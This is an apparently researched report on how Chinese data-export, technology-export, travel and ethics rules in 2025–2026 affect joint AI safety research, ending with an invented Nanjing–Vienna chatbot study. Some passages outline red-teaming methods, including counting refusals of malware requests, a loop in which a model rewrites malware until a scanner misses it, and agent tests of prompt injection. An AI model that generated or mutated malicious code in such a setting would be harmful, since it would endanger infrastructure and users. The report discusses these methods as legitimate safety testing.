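In 2023, certification was of little use to two independent universities. The 2024 provisions offer it to any exporter that could use the standard contract, but the detailed rules came later. The CAC and the market regulator issued them in October 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to Global Law Experts.

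According to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026), an exporter seeking certification must still inform the people concerned, obtain their separate consent and carry out an impact assessment. It then applies to a certification body that the CAC has approved.

For one project with one partner, the standard contract is probably simpler, because the university can use a fixed text and does not need an outside certifier's approval. Certification makes more sense for an institution that exports personal information regularly.

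### Duties that survive an exemption

An exemption removes the CAC procedure but leaves the privacy law in place. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2024) lists the remaining duties as telling people about the transfer, obtaining their consent, assessing the impact and keeping the data secure. Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* reports that the CAC restated the notice and consent duties in answers published on 24 July 2026.

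Consent also matters to exporters that do need an assessment. Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC had approved more than 90% of data exports in 2024. Most failures came from exporters that had not obtained the consent the law requires.

The authorities also check on exporters afterwards. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) lists transfers of personal information abroad among the regulators' priorities for 2026. In January 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office published two cases in which it had penalised unlawful transfers. One concerned a hotel company that had applied for a security assessment but still exported guests' data illegally, according to Conventus Law. The priorities Luo describes mainly concern apps and businesses, so they are little guide to how a regulator would treat a university.

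The lighter privacy duties that began in September 2026 may not help universities much, because a large university's students, staff, applicants and alumni could together exceed the limit of 100,000 people.

### How data becomes important

Every exemption for a joint project applies only if no important data is involved. Because the legal definition is based on the harm a leak could cause, a cautious administrator can apply it to almost any large or detailed dataset. Article 2 of the 2024 provisions limits this problem. Organisations must identify and declare important data, but they need not apply for an assessment if no government department or locality has told them the data is important or published it as such. The Chinese word for "told" (*gaozhi*) covers a notice to a single institution, so a university cannot rely only on the absence of a public list.

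The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, repeat this rule in Article 37. Because the State Council issued them, the CAC cannot withdraw the protection by itself. Under Article 29, organisations report the data they hold, and if the authorities confirm that any of it is important, they must promptly notify the organisation or publish the result.

An organisation with important data must now assess the risks every year, and also before sharing the data. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* describes how the measures that took effect on 20 August 2026 turned a brief requirement in the regulations into detailed rules. The measures also encourage holders of ordinary data to assess their risks at least every three years, according to the official summary on the news site 环球网.

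In May 2025 the CAC explained that an organisation does not break the rules or face a penalty if it fails to identify important data when the authorities have issued no rules or notice, according to Conventus Law. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) reports that once an organisation receives a notice, it has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to continue exporting the data. This protects a university from punishment for past exports, but a notice could still split a dataset halfway through a project, leaving part of it in London while the rest waits in Beijing.

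#### The national standard and the sector rules

The CAC also refers exporters to a national standard on classifying data, GB/T 43697-2024. Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* notes that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, and took effect on 1 October 2024. The standard grades data by what a leak would harm and how badly. Data that affects only one organisation or individual citizens generally does not count as important data. An annex lists signs that data may be important, including its usefulness for attacking critical infrastructure and its bearing on China's scientific strength. The first sign is fairly clear, but an ambitious AI laboratory could think the second applies to much of its work.

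Sector regulators are supposed to turn such signs into usable criteria. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* reports that the regulators for cars, finance and telecommunications have issued rules. The car industry gives the clearest evidence that vague categories can hinder legitimate exports. In *行稳致远*, an article for the law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain that the earlier car rules defined some important data only by its nature, without numerical limits or a link to how companies used it. Companies could not easily export data in these broad categories, even if they had a proper reason and the data had little to do with national security. In January 2026 eight government bodies issued a more precise guide.

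宋延敏 (2026), a scholar at the People's Public Security University of China, judges in *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径* that the legal framework for sending generative AI data across borders is still incomplete.

### Beijing's list for AI training data

The most detailed guidance on AI data comes from local government. Article 6 of the 2024 provisions lets free-trade zones write "negative lists" of data that still needs an export procedure, and exporters in a zone can send any other data abroad without one. According to SESEC, a provincial committee approves each list and files it with the CAC and the National Data Administration.

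Shanghai expanded its list in May 2026, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). In the same month Beijing issued one for nine fields, which Xinhua says applies across the whole city. One of the fields is AI training data. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* sets much looser limits for sensitive personal information in this field than the national rules do, if the exporter uses the data to train models, develop algorithms or test products:

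| Rule | No procedure | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | no exemption by number | fewer than 10,000 people | 10,000 or more |
| Beijing, text | fewer than 10,000 people | 10,000 to under 100,000 | 100,000 or more |
| Beijing, audio or images | fewer than 10,000 people | 10,000 to under 50,000 | 50,000 or more |

A Beijing AI company could therefore send 9,000 people's chat logs abroad for one of these uses without a contract, even if the logs include details of illnesses and debts. It would still need the users' separate consent.

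It is less clear whether a university can do the same. The Beijing Municipal Government's *负面清单申报指南（2026版）* (2026), a guide for applicants, allows public institutions registered in the zones to apply, which would include most universities there. But the AI part of the list refers to training data from companies in the AI field and defines training data as the input used to train a model, whereas a safety team may want logs only to measure how a model behaves. A university would do well to ask before relying on the list, or to let a company partner apply. District officials have ten working days for a first review, and then the city authorities examine the application.

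In August 2026 Xinhua mentioned that China's first AI case under a negative list had gone through in Beijing, but did not name the exporter or describe the data.

The list is much stricter about technical material. It treats any sensitive, high-value data from research and development as important if it bears on the industry's competitiveness. Examples include algorithm source code, data on key components, base-model data and test data. The list also covers text, images and audio that meet the general definition of important data.

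This affects the protection in Article 2, because an AI developer in Beijing can hardly claim that no locality has published anything about important AI data. A university has a better argument, since the AI part of the list is addressed to companies. Even for a company, the examples count only if they are sensitive, of high value and relevant to competition. Code that a developer has already published online does not seem to meet that test.

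### Training corpora, harmful requests and test results

A large training corpus is likely to reach the personal information thresholds before anyone has to decide whether it is important data. The threshold in Beijing's list is based on the number of people the content is about, not the number who supplied it. A collection of Chinese web pages big enough to train a modern language model would surely contain information about more than 1 million people, and its owner would need a security assessment for that reason alone. If the corpus is already freely available online, the foreign group can avoid the question by downloading its own copy.

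A corpus can also count as important data because of its content. The Beijing list's section on the drug industry includes databases of electronic medical records covering 100,000 people or more. A team that builds a test for medical chatbots from such a database can expect to face the question of whether the test is important data, and might face it again over a model trained on the records. Novels and ordinary forum posts seem much less likely to qualify, however many there are.

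A log of harmful requests is not necessarily important data, even if it looks alarming. Five thousand requests for poison recipes, written by volunteers for an experiment, reveal nothing about China that an enemy could use. The model's answers could be more sensitive if they contain instructions that work, because a leak might endanger public safety. Real logs from a nationwide chatbot are harder to judge. They could show what people in particular cities are angry about or planning, and the definition of important data includes data that could threaten social stability. A small sample without place names would carry less risk.

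Test results on critical systems are the most likely to count as important data. Beijing's list for the car industry includes unpublished major vulnerabilities, and security plans and system configurations for critical infrastructure, because attackers could use them. A record of how an AI agent broke into a real power company's control software fits that description closely, but the same agent's success rate on an imitation power station that researchers built from public software does not. Even if the record were not important data, the 2021 vulnerability rules could prevent a Chinese researcher from sharing an undisclosed flaw with a foreign co-author.

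Most safety results fall between these cases. "Test data" on Beijing's list could be read to include the rate at which a commercial model refuses dangerous requests. But a single percentage has little competitive value, and a company that publishes such figures in its own reports could not easily call them sensitive. It could more easily say that of full test transcripts from an unreleased model, since they may show competitors what the model can do.

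### What the CAC's figures show

The CAC had completed 298 security assessments by March 2025, according to figures reported by Arnold & Porter and other law firms. Of these, 44 involved important data. The CAC approved 37 of the 44 applications (84%), but only 325 of the 509 items of important data they listed (64%). A joint project could therefore win approval and still be barred from exporting the data it most needed. How often this happened cannot be determined from these totals, because some of the 184 refused items belonged to the failed applications.

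Organisations in Shanghai and Guangdong alone had submitted more than 800 formal applications by mid-2023. Almost two years later, regulators had completed only 298 assessments nationwide, so most of those applications cannot have reached a decision. Many had been incomplete, and the higher thresholds introduced in March 2024 probably made others unnecessary. The approval rate therefore covers only applicants who completed the process.

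MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) reports that the total had grown by only 13 since the end of 2024. The slow growth may mean that few exporters now need an assessment, or that institutions are avoiding the process by keeping their data in China. The CAC's totals do not separate research from business, so they do not show which explanation applies to universities.

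### Whether most research is now free to leave

The case for a generous reading rests on the text and the CAC's answers. Mondaq's *One Key Take Away From FAQ on Cross-Border Data Transfers* calls the May 2025 answers a significant relief because companies need not classify and report important data until their sector's authority issues rules or tells them to start. On this reading, a university can send invented prompts, scores and analysis abroad without asking the CAC, and can include non-sensitive information about its annotators with their consent.

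Chinese legal scholars have found gaps in this reading. In *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善*, 刘金瑞 (2024), of the China Law Society, asks whether exempt personal information always escapes the security assessment. The contract and certification protect individuals, while the assessment also protects the state. A large enough set of personal records could therefore matter to national security even if everyone in it had agreed to the export. 刘金瑞 wants the law to clarify how personal information relates to important data, and to treat certain exemptions as lifting only the controls that protect individuals.

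Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, an Atlantic Council study of health data, calls uncertainty a defining feature of Chinese data governance and expects regulators to keep treating important data both flexibly and conservatively. Thibaut also notes that health AI systems can involve sensitive user inputs, usage logs and outputs derived from protected medical data. The study focuses on multinational companies and on health and genetic data, which face extra rules, so its conclusions apply only partly to a university that tests chatbots.

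Thibaut cites an April 2025 Reuters report on major European research funders that had paused over China's data protection rules. The exemption for academic cooperation had taken effect 13 months earlier, so it had not reassured everyone. A month after the report, the CAC explained that organisations without sector rules or a notice would not be penalised for failing to identify important data.

The generous reading of the rules is the better one for data that is neither personal nor on a published list. The law supports it at two levels, and the CAC has repeated it in public. The case for it is much weaker for chat logs, because outside the Beijing list, exporting sensitive information about even one person still requires a contract or certification. It is also weaker for code, base-model data and test data from AI companies in Beijing, because the city has named these as possible important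 data.

Administrators who approve exports may remain cautious even where the law is clear because, like secrecy reviewers, they have more to lose by approving than by refusing. A Chinese group can make approval safer for them by keeping a dated record of the catalogues it checked and noting that no authority had notified the university that the data was important. If an authority later decides that it is, the record would help show that the university had no duty to apply for an assessment when it sent the files.

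## 2026: export controls on AI technology and limits on researchers' travel

A file with no personal information and no important data can still contain technology that China restricts. Until 2026 this rarely affected AI safety researchers, because the export catalogue listed only a few AI techniques, most of them commercial. The draft that MOFCOM and the science ministry published in October 2026 is much broader, covering large models, agents and some of the methods researchers use to test them.

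### The catalogue and its first AI entries

The two ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and most of it is unrelated to computing. The 2020 amendments added AI, restricting exports of speech recognition and of technology that recommends content to users by analysing their data. The American government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's business in the United States. The new entry on recommendation technology meant that ByteDance would need a licence to include TikTok's algorithm in the sale.

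The catalogue of December 2023 replaced those amendments, and the ministries revised it in July 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, that revision dropped traditional Chinese architecture and added battery technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 version, notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials review applications to export restricted items; other laws and regulations cover that.

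According to *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, technology that is neither prohibited nor restricted is "free", but the exporter must still register the contract with MOFCOM after signing it. A Chinese university that licenses ordinary software to a British one must therefore register the contract even if the software is not on the list, a requirement that academic partners could easily overlook.

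### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up founded in China, attracted wide attention in spring 2025 with an AI agent. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, describes what followed. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

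The order was based on investment review, so it does not show how MOFCOM would apply the export catalogue. But officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *South Reviews* describes the case as an important push towards the October draft. For researchers, the closest equivalent would be a professor who develops a safety tool at a Chinese university and then starts a company in Singapore to sell it.

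In the same report, Reuters said that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The talks covered both downloadable and closed models, and officials raised the idea of making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the public release of the most sensitive models. The October draft is milder than the talks or the proposal suggested, at least towards open models.

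### What Announcement No. 48 changed at once

MOFCOM's announcement of 16 October 2026 contains an order and a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

The order requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies on MOFCOM's online platform beforehand. It took effect on the day of publication, lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force, and covers exports that have begun but are not complete. Exporters must state on the form who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination country, what the recipient will use it for and the export's value. According to the ministry's published answers, exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

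Liu Xinyu, a partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, told Red Star News that registration resembles a preliminary step before a formal compliance review (*技术出海迎来精准管控！40项关键技术拟纳入出口禁限目录，专家解读*, 2026). A Chinese group should therefore expect MOFCOM to read what the group enters when it registers. But registration is not a licence, and the announcement sets no waiting period.

MOFCOM does not appear to have issued a final list by early December 2026. The ministries opened comments on the previous two revisions on 30 December 2022 and 2 January 2025. They took almost twelve months to publish the final version of the first and a little over six months for the second. At a similar pace, the registration duty could last until mid-2027 or beyond. The final tests may also differ from those in the draft.

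### When the draft would restrict a model

*South Reviews* sets out the draft's tests for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of these:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The parameter test is the easiest to apply. The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the threshold. *South Reviews* adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

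The ranking test is much harder to use because *South Reviews* does not say which ranking would count, and public leaderboards often disagree. A model could also drop out of the top ten a few months after release without anyone changing it. The test matters for models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the limit at 1.6 trillion parameters but is in the top ten, according to the magazine.

Training compute has to be estimated unless the developer publishes it. A common rule is

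*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

If a developer trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give 6 × (1.6 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.92 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the threshold. But many large Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". If this model used 50 billion parameters per token, counting only those would lower the estimate to 6 × 10^24, or 6% of the threshold.

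| Example | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, all parameters | 1.6 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.92 × 10^26 | 192% |
| The same model, active parameters only | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Small university model | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.08% |

The lower estimate for the large model is better because the developer's computers do not perform the other operations. It still leaves out later training in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, which can add a lot of computation. A developer near the threshold would have to use its own records. A university training its own small model would need more than a thousand times as much training to reach the limit, so it can do the calculation once and then disregard the compute test.

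#### Models trained on protected data

Whatever a model's size, the draft would prohibit its export if it provides services after training on core data and restrict its export if it was trained on important data, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Zhang Xin, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Red Star News that such models often carry industrial know-how and trade secrets.

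This could affect safety research more than the compute threshold does. Suppose a Beijing hospital and a university train a 7-billion-parameter medical chatbot on 150,000 patient records. Beijing's list of important data for the drug industry includes records on that scale. If the chatbot serves patients, its weights could be restricted, even though the model is tiny by the standards of the other tests. The words "provide services" may not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, but the hospital would be unwise to rely on that without asking MOFCOM.

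The rule also means that a university unsure whether its training data counts as important data cannot know whether a model trained on it is restricted. Under data law, the CAC has assured organisations that they need not treat data as important until someone tells them it is. MOFCOM has not said whether it will follow the same approach.

### Agents, software flaws and malicious code

For agents, the draft measures performance. *South Reviews* reports that meeting any row of this table would be enough for restriction:

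| Ability | Draft test |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing it and 90% success on the steps |
| Working in groups | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85% agreement |
| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and combining three or more with 90% success |

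A separate test covers agents that make very fast decisions in complex settings and outperform 90% of people in standard games. The draft would prohibit the export of an agent that meets the performance tests if it is mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

How an agent measures up to these figures depends on the tasks used to test it. An agent may succeed on 95% of steps when it books train tickets but on 60% when it repairs software. *South Reviews* mentions no standard set of tasks for the planning and tool tests. A Chinese laboratory that builds an agent with 200 tools to study prompt injection may therefore have to choose its own test before deciding whether to register.

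The two entries on cybersecurity affect safety work most directly. Xie and Huang report that the draft would restrict AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities and prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutating malicious code means rewriting it, for instance so that antivirus software no longer recognises it.

Safety researchers need to know whether a model can do this. They can start by giving it 500 written requests for malware and counting how many it refuses. The requests contain no technology for making malware, so the draft probably does not cover them. For a more realistic test, researchers can build a system in which the model writes a harmful program, runs it against a virus scanner and rewrites it until the scanner fails to detect it. The draft would prohibit that kind of technology, even though the researchers built it to measure a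 danger.

No licence is available for a prohibited technology, so the Chinese group could not send this system to a government testing institute in London. The group could still report how often the model succeeded, as long as it did not explain how to rebuild the system. A foreign group could send its own system to Beijing without breaking Chinese export rules, though its own government might object.

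Vulnerability discovery would be easier to share because restricted items can be licensed. The licence would cover the method for finding flaws, but the 2021 rules on reporting vulnerabilities would still govern any undisclosed flaw found using that method.

### What the draft leaves free or makes easier

The ministry spent more of its explanation on what it would not control than on what it would. Some activities fall outside the draft. Others count as exports but can use an automatic licence, which the ministry says will take effect almost as soon as the exporter files.

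| What the Chinese side does with restricted technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use a model through a programming interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology already public through open-source release or an academic paper | Outside the controls |
| Installs a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Releases AI technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
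| Carries out joint research using overseas resources | Automatic licence |
| Takes part in writing international standards | Automatic licence |
| Runs a model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs a model on a foreign partner's servers | Ordinary licence |

The public-technology exclusion matters most for researchers abroad. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that it covers models already released openly. A group in Toronto can download and analyse the open version of Kimi K3 without a Chinese licence. It cannot do the same with ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept the weights private.

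The phrase "using overseas resources" narrows the joint research category. A project that trains a safety monitor on a British university's computers would seem to qualify. The case is weaker if the British group supplies only ideas and wants a copy of the weights. Liu Xinyu pointed out that detailed rules for automatic licences did not yet exist, so it is unclear how much proof MOFCOM will require.

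The automatic licence also appears to be available only for restricted items. Liu Xinyu reads the draft as treating open-source release as a form of export. On that reading, the owner of a restricted model must file before releasing it, and nobody may release prohibited technology, such as the malware-rewriting system, as open source.

For items that are not prohibited, Zhang Xin's account of what must stay in China is a useful guide. It includes the weights of controlled models, core training data, source code, important algorithm documents and the inner workings of highly sensitive agents, but not ordinary model answers or test scores. This is a scholar's interpretation and does not bind MOFCOM, though it is consistent with the ministry's decision not to restrict access through programming interfaces.

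### Sharing before publication

Researchers usually need each other's material before it is published. Suppose a Chinese company plans to release a model with 2.3 trillion parameters in March and wants a laboratory in Berlin to check it in February. Under the draft, sending the weights in February would be an export of restricted technology. In March the company could release the same weights publicly with an automatic licence, and the laboratory could then download them freely.

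The order is bad for safety because an outside test is most useful while the company can still delay the release. If the February test counts as joint research using overseas resources, it might also get an automatic licence. Otherwise the company can give testers access through a programming interface, which is enough to find out whether the model gives dangerous answers. Tests that need the weights would have to wait for the release.

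The company may be able to avoid this by keeping the weights in Beijing and letting the Berlin group submit analysis programs that run there and return only results. Nothing restricted would leave China, so this seems closer to a programming interface than to deployment abroad. However, the ministry's examples do not include this arrangement, and the argument would fail if the remote users could copy the weights.

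During training, developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, which safety researchers use to see when an unwanted behavior first appears. Developers often release only the final version. The public-technology exclusion would not obviously cover the unreleased checkpoints, although they are usually less capable than the model anyone can download. Checkpoints of a 2.3-trillion-parameter model would still meet the parameter test, because they have as many parameters as the final version.

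Draft papers raise a similar difficulty. Publishing a paper puts its technology in the public domain, but the ministry's list of automatic licences mentions open-source release but not first publication in a paper. If releasing restricted code is an export, first publication of a detailed restricted method arguably is too. MOFCOM probably does not want to license academic papers, and most papers leave out much of what a reader would need to copy a leading model. Still, a Chinese author whose paper describes an unpublished method for finding software flaws has reason to ask before emailing the draft abroad.

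For ordinary work, the simplest solution is to publish the paper and its code once the paper has passed secrecy review, then continue the joint work from the public version. The group loses some of its lead over competitors by doing this.

### Does unpaid sharing have to be registered?

The registration duty already applies, so a joint project cannot wait for the final list to answer this. Xinhua's copy of the announcement gives four triggers:

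1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
2. The owner licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller changes to someone abroad.
4. MOFCOM requires registration in some other situation, by notice or similar means.

None of them mentions payment. The second is the most likely to apply to research, because universities often send weights or code under a written licence that limits use to the project. Such a licence is free, but it still permits the use of Chinese technology abroad. If the technology is on the draft list, the Chinese university should register.

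A collaboration agreement could also meet the first trigger. Many agreements give both universities a share in joint inventions. If the Chinese side contributes a listed technology and the agreement makes the foreign side part-owner, some ownership has moved abroad. The third trigger covers company sales like the Manus deal and would seldom affect a collaboration between two universities.

Clifford Chance notes that the regulations define technology exports to include transfers through "economic and technical cooperation" as well as trade and investment, and concludes that almost any transfer abroad must comply. The argument against registration is that the announcement is addressed to "technology export operators" and calls for an expected price, which suggests trade. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes no one on universities, but reports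 the view of Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, that the duty extends beyond traditional technology transfers.

Early practice also suggests that exporters should not assume a free transfer is exempt from registration. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. Open-source releases earn no licence fee, but the report does not identify which company registered which transaction, and the two leading companies may have registered out of caution. It does show that the process could take less than a week.

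The rules are less clear about informal sharing. A Chinese student who explains an unpublished method on a video call has signed no licence and transferred no ownership. The conversation may still be an export under the wider regulations, which include technical services and the transfer of technical secrets, without meeting any of the first three triggers. Asking MOFCOM would be sensible if the technology is listed, but the question should not arise for the great majority of safety projects, which use small or public models.

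### Reasons for the controls and objections to them

MOFCOM gives safety as its main reason for the AI entries. In its answers, the ministry warns that attackers could target critical infrastructure with systems that write malicious code, and that such systems could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It also says that the controls will help keep AI under human control. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

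The safety reason is persuasive for malicious code but much less so for restricting models by their world ranking, since a top-ten model may be commercially valuable without being dangerous. The entries on chip design and large computing clusters are easier to explain as protection of Chinese industry. *South Reviews* describes the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance, which fits poorly with the ministry's description of it as routine.

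AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, also links the draft to competition with Washington. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might respond with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network. If it did, a joint project could need permission from both governments for the same exchange. But the draft appeared only weeks after the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI, so the controls have not prevented official contact on safety.

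Yuyuan Tantian defends the Chinese approach as based on technical measurements and open to all, unlike American rules, which depend on the destination. The ministry weakens this claim in its own answers by promising easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. A group in a member country would get better treatment than an equally careful group elsewhere.

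The same explainer makes a good case for openness. Testing a model costs far less than training it, so once the weights are public, researchers in many countries can look for faults and build tools to fix them. This supports the lenient treatment of open-source releases. It also supports giving trusted testers the weights before release, but the draft provides no clear way to do so.

### Limits on who may travel

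People can also take knowledge out of China when they travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The agencies chose people working on advanced AI whom they considered strategically important.

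The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter and gives no public test for who counts as strategically important. A foreign partner therefore cannot tell from a colleague's job title whether that person needs permission to travel. The private firms named in the report employ many of the people who know most about how leading Chinese models behave, so restricting even a few of them could keep important speakers from a safety workshop. The report is weaker evidence about professors, who may face their universities' own travel rules.

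Exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 have a clearer legal form. According to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), the rules let the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they consider that person a potential threat to the country's technological security. When the government announced the rules in July, it said they were aimed at people who break export controls or technology import and export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

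Under these rules, a professor who sends restricted weights to London without a licence could create a problem for the university and also be barred from travelling to the next conference there. Failing to register a listed technology might also count as a breach of the technology export rules, although officials would still have to find a danger to security. The rules also provide for exit bans of six months to three years for citizens who return after illegal acts abroad that harmed national security or interests.

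Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's government body for China policy, argued that the rules give legal cover to border practices that previously had none and give officials more discretion. Taiwan has its own reasons to criticise Beijing, which treats Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens. But his point about discretion is sound, because a "potential threat" is a prediction about what someone might do and is hard to disprove.

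Foreign researchers face a smaller but more definite risk. The authorities may refuse them entry for one to five years if they make false statements in a visa application. A scientist who applies as a tourist and then spends a week in a partner's laboratory could lose access to the project for longer than its grant lasts. The host and visitor should agree on how to describe the visit before the visitor applies.

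## One joint project under the rules of December 2026

The project in this section is invented. A public university in Nanjing and a university in Vienna want to measure how often a Chinese company's chatbot helps users who ask for something harmful, and when in its training it began to do so. The company gives the Nanjing group the conversation logs of 40,000 users. The group picks 5,000 real requests from them as test prompts and runs each one 40 times, which produces 200,000 model outputs. It pays 300 annotators to grade the outputs. The Vienna group wants copies of the logs, prompts and outputs, as well as details of the annotators, an unreleased checkpoint and the draft paper.

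A Chinese state grant pays for Nanjing's share. Nanjing has exported no other personal information this year, and no authority has told it or the company that any of the data is important. Nanjing has also filtered the logs to remove health, financial and other sensitive details. The model has 300 billion parameters, took about 9 × 10^24 operations to train and ranks well outside the world's top ten.

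| Item | What the Chinese side must do | Who decides | Official time | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | Pass ethics review | University committee | 30 days, extendable | Institution's judgement |
| Chat logs | Notice, separate consent, impact assessment | Nanjing | None | Settled by the text, if the filter worked |
| Annotators' details | The same | Nanjing | None | Settled by the text |
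| Test prompts | The same, because they come from the logs | Nanjing | None | Settled by the text |
| Model outputs | Search for personal information, then treat any as above | Nanjing | None | Institution's judgement |
| Checkpoint | Compare with MOFCOM's draft list; register the contract | The company | Days | Unclear in part |
| Draft paper | Secrecy review before Vienna sees it | Nanjing | No limit | Institution's judgement |

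Because of the state grant, the datasets must also go through Nanjing's own security and secrecy review, which has no deadline and could easily take longer than anything in the table.

### Why the generative AI rules exempt the tests

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes universities, research institutes, companies and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

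The measures are mainly meant to control what reaches a mass audience. A provider must stop its service from generating illegal content, and if the service could shape public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. These duties make little sense for a model on a laboratory server. They would also make red-teaming very hard, since researchers deliberately try to make a model produce content that a public service must suppress. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion, and the government added it after public comment.

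The rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, have a similar limit. They apply to internet information services in China, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun. The deep synthesis rules also cover those who give such services technical support, so Nanjing could come under them if it built a safety filter for the company's live chatbot.

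Nanjing would probably lose the exclusion if it collected its logs by opening a chatbot to anyone. The measures do not define "the public", but the term probably covers 40,000 strangers who answered an advertisement, and hardly covers 300 annotators with contracts and passwords. Taking the logs from the company avoids this problem. But the company runs a public service, so Article 11 forbids it to give users' inputs to others unlawfully, and it needs the users' consent before it can give Nanjing any logs.

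### Ethics review

The project still needs ethics review despite the exclusion. The science ministry's general ethics measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), in force since December 2023, require review of research that uses people's personal information. Under Article 12, an international project of this kind may start only after it has passed the review prescribed in each partner's country. It is unclear what Vienna must produce if Austrian rules prescribe no review for such a study. A letter from its ethics committee confirming that no review is required would be a sensible substitute.

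In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued further measures for AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates in full. The measures cover AI research in China that may pose ethical risks to, among other things, human dignity, public order, or life and health. That includes testing whether a chatbot helps people hurt themselves, but would not include studying how it does arithmetic.

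The project leader applies to the university's AI ethics committee. The application includes the research plan, the partners' legal documents, the funding, the sources of the data, the testing methods, an assessment of the risks and an emergency plan. The committee then considers six matters:

- whether the work benefits people enough to justify its risks
- fairness, including how the researchers chose the training data
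- whether users can control the system and it holds up under unusual conditions
- how openly the researchers explain its purpose, workings and risks
- whether records allow someone to trace a failure to its cause
- privacy

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the August 2025 draft, has no separate heading for privacy, unlike the final text. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "misuse and abuse" of their technology as well as its intended use, while the final text mentions only its expected application, which is an odd change from a safety researcher's point of view. Nanjing should probably cover misuse anyway, because the project studies it.

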